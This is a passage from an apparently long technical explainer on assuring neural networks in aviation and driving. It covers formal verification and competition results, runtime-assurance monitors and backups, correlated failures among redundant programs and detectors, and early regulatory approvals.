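Each ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases to check, so $n$ such units give up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

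Verifiers get around most of the splitting with bound propagation, which carries formulas through the network instead of separate minimum and maximum values. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. In the example, $h_2$ never rises above the line $0.5x$ and never falls below the line $\alpha(x - 0.5)$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines into the formula for $y$ gives

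$$0.5x \;\le\; y \;\le\; x - \alpha(x - 0.5)$$

The upper bound is 1 with $\alpha = 0$, no better than before, and 0.5 with $\alpha = 1$, which is exact and requires no splitting. The bound improves because it accounts for $h_1$ and $h_2$ depending on the same $x$. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

Straight lines are not always enough. Three units can form a bump:

$$y = \max(0,\, x - 0.25) - 2\max(0,\, x - 0.5) + \max(0,\, x - 0.75)$$

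This $y$ rises from 0 to 0.25 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls back to 0. The best upper bound from straight lines over the whole range is 0.5, twice the true maximum. If the verifier cuts the range of $x$ in half and bounds each half, it gets exactly 0.25 for both. In this strategy, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds, stops wherever they are tight enough, and splits wherever they are not.

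In the worst case, verification time still grows exponentially with the number of units or, if the verifier splits the inputs, with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 pieces. Doing the same to the 128 pixels of the small runway network gives about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

### From days to seconds

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle a single hidden layer of perhaps 10 to 20 units. Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets ReLU units temporarily take values that violate the ReLU formula, then corrects them one by one. It splits a unit into cases only when necessary, and many units never need splitting.

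"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of Reluplex on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 units each. The paper proves, for instance, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when it is close and on a collision course. Researchers have since used the paper's ten properties as a standard test. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

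*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools perform on the same problems. The organisers of this annual contest run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. They allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, and three tools solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, PyRAT, took between one and three seconds on each of the first 45. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, but much of it is due to better bounds.

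The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results on individual sets of problems vary much more:

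| Task | Weights and biases | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

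Difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how much the inputs may vary and how many units could then be in either state. The winner proved every property of the network with 138 million weights, partly because some of those properties let only a single pixel change. On the smallest network in the table, no tool outside the top two solved more than 9 of the 80 problems. The creators of the transformer and 100-class sets removed the easiest problems, so those rows understate what the tool can do on typical images.

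For traffic signs, the tools found a counterexample in all 36 problems they solved, so they did not prove any sign safe from small changes to its pixels.

The hardest problem set in the main track used image networks whose developers had trained them to be easy to verify. The best tool solved 38 of the 60 problems (63%), but the set's creators had chosen 18 of the 60 because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them within 1,000 seconds. In their full survey, which is more informative, 5% of 60,000 combinations of network and image ran out of time. For one network, the share was 14%.

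That survey also shows how much less accurate a provable network can be. One of the networks classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These are research networks tested on a standard collection of tiny photographs, but a regulator could hardly accept a safety argument that covers only about a third of the images.

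### Trusting the verifier and its arithmetic

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did this once and Agate 955 times, which Agate's developer partly blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to notice than false alarms, because anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the competition winner solved only 123. This may be a real advance, but the set is a poor test for false proofs because its creators had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers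 made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave no wrong answers.

Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every verifier to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. A regulator would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

A correct verifier can still prove something about the wrong arithmetic. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. An extreme example makes the effect easy to see:

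$$h = \max(0,\; x + 16{,}777{,}216), \qquad y = h - 16{,}777{,}216$$

In exact arithmetic, $y = x$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has too few digits to store the sum of $x$ and such a large number, so the computer rounds $x$ away and outputs $y = 0$ for every $x$ in this range. A verifier using exact arithmetic could therefore prove that $y = 1$ when $x = 1$, even though the onboard computer would output 0.

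Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and rounding normally affects only the last few digits. These small errors matter when an output lies close to a limit or two advisories have nearly equal scores. The result can also depend on the order in which a processor adds the numbers, so two computers may produce different results for the same borderline input.

The competition's earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so the organisers could in principle have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. The 2026 rules require the input to lie strictly within the limits and use one fixed software setup to compute the output. If that output breaks the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that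 borderline results can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

A verifier can guard against rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which can only loosen the bounds. The bounds must also allow for the onboard computer's arithmetic, which may add numbers in a different order. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound for computer arithmetic when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. Converting the weights to a shorter number format requires a new proof.

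### Describing what a camera could see

For ACAS Xu, engineers can define a useful set of inputs in one line, such as every position within a certain distance and angle. For camera images, most proofs let each pixel vary independently by a small amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that if the permitted change is large enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one, the set also contains images that no camera could form. The proof may then fail because of one of these impossible images. If the permitted change is small, the proof covers sensor noise but not darkness or fog.

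Some benchmarks use more realistic changes, but over very small ranges. In one set from the competition, the camera moves through an indoor scene by distances on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best tools solved 99 of 100 problems.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. The competition includes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its creators joined it to a generator that takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and draws the corresponding view. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. A proof about the combined network covers only the images the generator can draw.

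Ghalan and colleagues use a simulator to define the set instead. At each position on a road, they record one image in clear weather and another from exactly the same viewpoint in fog, at night or with a low sun. They then consider every blend of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The verifier now has one unknown number, $s$, instead of thousands of independent pixels. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces, which let them bound the output of networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units. The largest has about 340 times as many units as an ACAS Xu network.

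The first attempt used a mathematical model of fog. Its images resembled the simulator's fog reasonably well, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to them, so the model was abandoned. Judging a disturbance model by eye can therefore be misleading. The blends are also a simplification, since mixing a daytime image with a night-time one does not reproduce the long shadows of dusk.

To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they worked out how far a constant error would push the car sideways:

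$$\text{largest safe steering error} = \frac{2Ld}{v^2T^2}$$

Here $L$ is the distance between the axles (3.0 m), $d$ is the free space on each side of the car within its lane (0.67 m), $v$ is the speed (8.9 m/s, or 20 mph) and $T$ is how long the error lasts. They set $T$ to 1.85 seconds, which gives a limit of about 0.8 degrees. The verifier bounds the change in steering at each position, and the network passes if the average over the route stays within the limit. They chose the average because brief errors in opposite directions cancel out on the road.

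They studied a highway and an urban road, and trained two networks for each: one on clear images only, and one on all four conditions. Excluding clear weather, where the result is zero by definition, leaves six cases per road. On the highway, all six verdicts matched the results of the simulator drives, but they had fitted $T$ to those drives, which weakens this evidence. On the urban road, with $T$ unchanged, four of six matched.

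Both mismatches were on the cautious side. The network trained on all conditions drove safely in fog and at night but did not pass, because the calculation allows fog or darkness to vary in strength between positions in whatever pattern pushes the car furthest to one side.

Two of the matches are less reassuring. The network trained only on clear images left its lane on the urban road in full fog and in full low sun, yet its average steering error at full strength was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. The error exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths, where it reached 101% in fog and 187% in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues see this as a sign that verification finds failures between the test conditions. But the failed drives took place at full strength, so the intermediate results do not explain them. A more likely explanation for the low errors at full strength is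 that they were averaged over 133 positions along the route. A steering error lasting a few seconds is enough to take the car out of its lane but barely changes that average.

### Safe at each step and unsafe over time

A collision-avoidance network gives new advice every second, but most of the ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice. Suppose a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead, as one property requires, but alternates between left and right. It would satisfy the property every second, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead. To prove that the aircraft will not collide, engineers have to analyse the network and aircraft together as a closed loop.

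Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, exhaustively checked the prototype networks. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each one. The method works for a network of any size or type, as long as the grid does not have too many points.

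Their program works backwards from collisions:

1. Take a small group of states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.
2. Calculate every state from which a given turn could have led there one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points in that set, and keep only the states in which they would really have advised that turn.
4. Repeat from the remaining states, one second further back each time.
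5. Stop when no states remain, in which case these collisions cannot happen, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. The system starts working at that distance, so the program has found a complete path from a normal encounter to a collision.

Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. When the program could not prove the rounded system safe even under these conditions, they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without any rounding. They could guarantee the rounded system's safety only under tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft that received the advice.

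These networks were research prototypes, not the version of ACAS Xu that the industry later standardised. Verifiers in the competition now complete 139 single-step proofs on them, but those proofs do not rule out a collision.

### Safety nets for a complete table

Rounding the inputs also makes it possible to correct a network completely, provided that someone has a table of right answers. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, call the result a safety net. They tested it on simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical ACAS X logic. The method has three steps:

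1. Train the networks on every entry in the decision table, keeping none back. The aim is to memorise the table, so overfitting does no harm.
2. Compare the networks' advice with the table's at every grid point, and store a correction wherever they differ.
3. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point and look it up in the corrections. Run the network only if the point is not there.

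The combined system gives the same advice as the decision table at every grid point, however good or bad the networks are, but worse networks need more corrections. The comparison should use the version of the network that will run on the aircraft, since a small rounding difference could change the advice at a point where two scores are nearly equal.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
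| Varying inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one answer per second.

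The memory saving is smaller than it seems. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB (about 4,300 million bytes) that a table-based ACAS X needs, but their simplified versions have far fewer grid points than that system. A plain list of the right advice, with one byte per grid point, would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one. The list would behave identically without a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list needs. For the horizontal version, the networks alone are larger than the list.

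For a situation between grid points, the guarantee covers only the advice for the nearest grid point. The original table-based system blends the scores of neighbouring points, so the two systems can give different advice in the same situation. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about nine degrees apart on average. At a distance of 10,000 feet, an error of half that spacing misplaces the other aircraft by nearly 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that defines a near-collision.

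Rounding helps with assurance because the network receives only inputs that its developers have checked, so it cannot behave unexpectedly between grid points. A closed-loop analysis like Bak and Tran's could answer the remaining question of whether the rounded advice keeps aircraft apart.

An earlier version of the safety net avoided rounding by combining the corrections with formal verification. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They added every box without a proof to the corrections. This method covers the states between grid points, but they applied it to only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time input.

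Adding each missing input multiplies the number of grid points. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 120 knots, while the standards allow up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion points for each horizontal network, compared with 53,792 in their study.

The method also needs the right answer for every grid point. The ACAS X table supplies those answers, but no table gives the aircraft's position for every image a runway camera could record.

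## Monitors and backup systems around the network

In runtime assurance, engineers design the rest of the system so that the network's errors do no harm, instead of showing that the network is nearly always right. Most of the evidence then concerns conventional components, which engineers can assess under DO-178C.

### The simplex architecture

The usual design is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It has four parts:

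1. A complex controller, which may contain a network, does the normal work.
2. A monitor checks the state of the vehicle and the commands that the complex controller proposes.
3. A switch transfers control when the monitor finds that a command could lead to danger.
4. A simple backup controller, which performs less well but is easier to verify, keeps the vehicle safe.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The complex controller in such a design can be a human pilot.

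| Part | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|
| Complex controller | Nothing about its safety, but it must be unable to disable the other parts |
| Monitor | It accepts a command only if the backup could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards |
| Switch | It transfers control within a known time |
| Backup | From any state in a defined safe set, it keeps the vehicle in that set |

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) formally states the conditions that the monitor and backup must meet. Under these conditions, commands that the monitor has verified and commands from the backup are both safe, and the system carries out no others. The proof uses no property of the complex controller, so it holds for a network of any size. It does assume that the vehicle starts in the safe set, the sensors work, and the developers' model of the vehicle is correct.

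The standards body ASTM International has a practice, F3269, for bounding the behaviour of complex aircraft functions in this way. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the 2017 edition, which covers uncrewed aircraft.

### When the switch must act

The hardest part to design is usually the rule for switching, because the backup can only help if it takes over in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 33 metres to stop. A monitor that switched when an obstacle was 33 metres away would be too late if it checked only every half-second, since the car could have covered another 10 metres since the last check. The complex controller might also have been accelerating, say at 3 m/s². The safe switching distance is therefore

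$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b} = 10 + 0.4 + 38.5 \approx 49 \text{ metres}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the time between checks, $a$ the acceleration and $b$ the braking rate. Any delay in the switch or the brakes adds to this.

When vehicles can also steer, a monitor needs more than a single distance. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calculates the car's reachable set, which is every position it could get to within a short time. It switches to the backup if that set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. Larger sets are safer, but they make the backup intervene in situations the network would have handled.

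Designers also have to decide when the network may take control again. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup stays in control permanently in the traditional design. Other designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), switch back once the system is safe and stable.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. The monitor accepts a new command only if it can confirm that the backup has a safe plan to follow it. If the check fails, the system carries out the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. In simulations, networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although some of their commands were unsafe. Developers still have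 to trust the check, including its model of how the aircraft move.

### Multiplying small probabilities

Many monitors have not been proven to work, so engineers can only estimate how often they do. Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and tests suggest that its monitor misses one dangerous situation in 10,000. Multiplying these gives one undetected failure in 10 million hours, which is the tolerated rate for hazardous failures. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss a danger when the network fails than at other times.

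Difficult conditions often affect both. Suppose that low sun occurs in 1% of hours and accounts for all the network's failures and all the monitor's misses. To keep the same averages, the network must fail once in ten low-sun hours, and the monitor must miss one danger in a hundred in those hours. The rate of undetected failures is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 hours. This is a hundred times worse than the first calculation, even though the network and monitor fail independently of each other within the low-sun hours. In general,

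$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_N]\,E[\theta_M] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_N, \theta_M)$$

where $\theta_N$ and $\theta_M$ are the probabilities that the network and the monitor fail in a given condition. The first term is the simple product, and the covariance is the correction for conditions that are hard for both. It can be negative if the monitor works best where the network is weakest, and designers should aim for this. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) traces the theory to work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, which Littlewood and Miller extended in 1989.

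As with multiple versions of a program, directly measuring the dependence between the monitor's failures and the network's takes as much testing as measuring the complete system. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one in 10,000 of the network's failures, testers need to observe about 30,000 such failures without a miss. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

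*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) would still let developers of driving systems set separate, easier test targets for redundant channels if they document an analysis of the channels' independence or use a statistical model that includes dependence.

### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

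Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 on which version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number in common would have been less than one. As a monitor for version 8, version 20 would have had an overall error rate of less than one in 1,000, but it would have been wrong on every input where version 8 failed. Two wrong programs may still give different answers, so comparing their outputs could have exposed some of these failures.

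About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may give less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Using a different language often made no difference. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and in 81 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

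Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. However, one program had 10,469 failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it did little about mistakes that the programs shared. The most common of these was drawing the wrong kind of circle around three points.

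### Networks that fail together

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured errors shared by networks that detect objects in simulated driving images. An error was a missed object or a false detection. One detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4% of objects. In a mixed group of five detectors, all five were wrong on 4.4% of objects and at least one was wrong on 37.2%. No detector in the group can therefore have had an error rate above 37.2%, and even if all five had reached that rate, independent errors would have coincided on only 0.7% of objects.

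Their results also show roughly how well a second detector would work as a monitor that raises an alarm when it disagrees with YOLOv8n. The published averages are enough to calculate limits:

| Second detector | Both wrong | Share of YOLOv8n's errors detected | False alarms, as a share of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 15.6% | At most 20% | At least 5.6% |
| SSD | 15.3% | At most 21% | At least 8.1% |
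| RetinaNet | 10.0% | At most 48% | At least 4.5% |
| FCOS | 7.8% | At most 60% | At least 7.7% |

YOLOv5n comes from the same family as YOLOv8n, so the large overlap is not surprising. SSD has a different design but does hardly any better, so developers have to measure the overlap instead of inferring it from the architecture. Even FCOS, the best of these monitors, would miss at least four in ten of the errors, far more than one in 10,000.

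Adding cameras helped less than adding different networks. When YOLOv8n ran on five cameras placed up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, all five results were still wrong for 9.7% of objects. The three-camera runway system has a similar weakness because darkness affects every camera at once.

Different types of sensor should share fewer weaknesses, but they still share some. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that radar and lidar both miss because their algorithms cannot separate it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it.

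*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models had more strongly correlated errors. If this is also true of perception networks, a second network will become a less useful check as both improve, because they will share more of their remaining errors.

### Detecting inputs outside the operational design domain

A monitor can also check whether the network is working in the conditions it was built for. One way is to measure those conditions directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They express the operational design domain as ranges of speed, light, rainfall and visibility. During operation, a statistical model combines the current readings with evidence about the network and its data to estimate how likely the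 object detector is to be right.

They also refine the ranges with rules that an algorithm learns from simulations. Two of the published rules contradict each other for a car driving at 60 km/h in light rain, probably because one lacks an upper speed limit. An advantage of explicit rules is that a reviewer can find such an error by reading them.

Explicit ranges cannot cover everything that might appear in an image. Out-of-distribution detectors therefore compare the input itself with the training data. In one common design, a second network learns to compress and rebuild training images. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more ordinary ones.

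The safety cage in the SMIRK braking system, which includes such a detector, removed about 93% of the network's false detections, though only in tests with cubes and pyramids. But it also rejected about 3% of the correct detections of pedestrians within 50 metres.

A false-alarm rate of 3% is high for a camera that takes ten images a second, because it produces an unnecessary alarm about every three seconds. Designers can wait for several alarms in a row before switching to the backup, but waiting uses time that the backup may need. In the braking example above, five images take half a second, during which the car covers another 10 metres.

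Most of a detector's alarms can also be false if unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Only about 2% of its alarms will be correct, so a crew or control system that has to respond to every alarm will mostly be responding to false ones.

The more basic limitation is that detecting an unfamiliar image is different from detecting a wrong answer. The runway network does badly at night, but a detector would probably accept night images as familiar because the training data included many of them. A detector's real performance is also difficult to measure, because testers have to choose the unfamiliar images and the aircraft may encounter something they did not think of.

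### The dependability and trustworthiness views

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of how to assure a system that contains a neural network. In the dependability view, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component, which is infeasible for a neural network. They should therefore trust the network as little as possible and protect the system with guards, layers of simpler components that check the network or limit what it can do. In the trustworthiness view, engineers try to assure the network itself. Learning assurance and proofs about a network mostly belong to this second view.

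Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first but accept that many systems need both. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that the goal should be "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", and that the architecture should prevent any single failure from causing an accident.

The dependability view works well when a guard can get reliable information without a network. Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position, its motion and a map of the terrain. The safety nets for collision avoidance have a table of correct answers. In both cases, a conventional program can do the check.

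Perception is much harder. A guard meant to stop a car from hitting pedestrians needs data on where they are. If that data comes from the network, the guard will miss every pedestrian the network misses. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby themselves maintain that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by a learned perception system. The aerospace research cooperative AVSI (2020) made the limits of the simplex architecture one of the four questions for its project on certifying machine learning.

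Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the guard may also use AI, as long as it differs from the main system. They suggest several ways to reduce the trust this requires, including more layers of defence and very narrow operational design domains. They want AI-based checkers to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". But demonstrating this means assuring a neural network, which the dependability view was meant to avoid. This may be easier if the guard's network is smaller and has a simpler job, but the developers still need evidence that the two networks rarely fail together.

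A stronger reply is that the guard can often answer a simpler question than the network does. A car's main system has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and signs, whereas an emergency brake may only need to know that something solid is ahead. Bansal and colleagues use a conventional algorithm that groups lidar readings into obstacles. Under stated conditions, it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

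$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 0.1 metres, the guard would detect an obstacle half a metre tall from 40 metres away. With the braking rate used above and half a second of delay at constant speed, the car could stop in that distance from about 69 km/h. The guarantee therefore sets a speed limit, and lower obstacles require a lower one.

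This check on perception is independent but narrow. It determines whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. It assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. In the earlier version of the design, the only response was a full stop, so the car also braked for harmless objects beside its lane.

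To reduce this unnecessary braking, Bansal and colleagues let the guard use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. They prove that this preserves the guarantee if only obstacle detection fails. They justify this condition by treating lane detection as independent, meaning that neither output feeds into the other. However, in their main test both outputs come from the same network, and glare could make both wrong at once. The guard might then ignore a real obstacle because it appeared to be in another lane.

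Bansal and colleagues account for this case in their calculations and describe the extra risk as marginal. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error causes a failure by itself, $f_2$ the probability that an obstacle error causes one without a guard, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the guard. If both kinds of error occur, the probability of failure is $f_1$ with the earlier guard and $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ with the new one. With invented values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, it rises from 10% to 46%. The extra risk is marginal overall only if the two errors rarely happen together, so the developers would have to measure how often they do.

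Zheng and colleagues extend the dependability view to much larger models. They would use one to turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties that conventional software can check. The model would also have to output "unknown" when conditions fall outside its stated assumptions. A checker could reject a description in which a car jumps 50 metres between two images. It could not detect that the model had left a pedestrian out of every image, unless another sensor detected the pedestrian.

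## What regulators have approved and how fielded systems have performed

In civil aviation, regulators are known to have made formal decisions on only a few neural networks, which perform limited tasks. The best documented one suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot.

### A cruise-altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, calls the function Recommended Cruise Level. A conventional program could do the same job but would need a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. A poor suggestion would mostly waste fuel.

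Collins chose such a minor function on purpose. Kyle Ford, an engineer at the company, said in a panel discussion that the function was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

The FAA handled the project through an issue paper, a document that records how an applicant will deal with a question the existing rules don't settle. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, Collins began with a white paper covering:

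- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements.

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its technical standard orders, which set minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment. Being only one part of larger software did not reduce the assurance required for the network.

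Ford told the panel that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, not by how engineers implemented it. But much of the white paper concerned the data and the training. The agency therefore received much evidence about how Collins had developed the model, even though it prefers to evaluate the finished model and the function's failure would hardly matter.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that the project shows new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. This is a little generous, because an agreed means of compliance establishes what evidence the FAA will accept but is not a record of safe operation. They also publish no accuracy figures, so an outsider can't tell how accurate the network had to be.

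Ford also stressed that the network is frozen and always gives the same output for the same input. This makes tests repeatable and lets an investigator reproduce a failure, but the output can still be wrong.

### A runway-overrun alert

European approvals have taken longer than expected. EASA has had a short special condition for machine-learning systems, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, since April 2022. In October 2024 its AI programme manager said the agency's framework would allow a first certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

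The first approval may have come in July 2026. Donald (2026), in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA*, reports that EASA approved a system that warns the crew when the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. The system continuously recalculates landing performance before and after touchdown.

Donald mentions "predictive algorithms" but not neural networks. The evidence that the system contains them comes from Brazil, where the regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI in aircraft in December 2025 and linked it to the certification of Embraer's runway-overrun alert. Embraer had used multilayer perceptrons (ordinary layered networks) with frozen weights. ANAC did not name the aircraft model. Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* puts the Brazilian certification of the E2 system in 2026,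 slightly later than ANAC's announcement. The two systems are probably the same, but none of these accounts confirms it.

Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* offers some circumstantial support, because it had named runway-overrun alerts as a likely first application in Europe, followed by traffic detection. But EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities explains its approach to AI at some length without naming any system it has approved.

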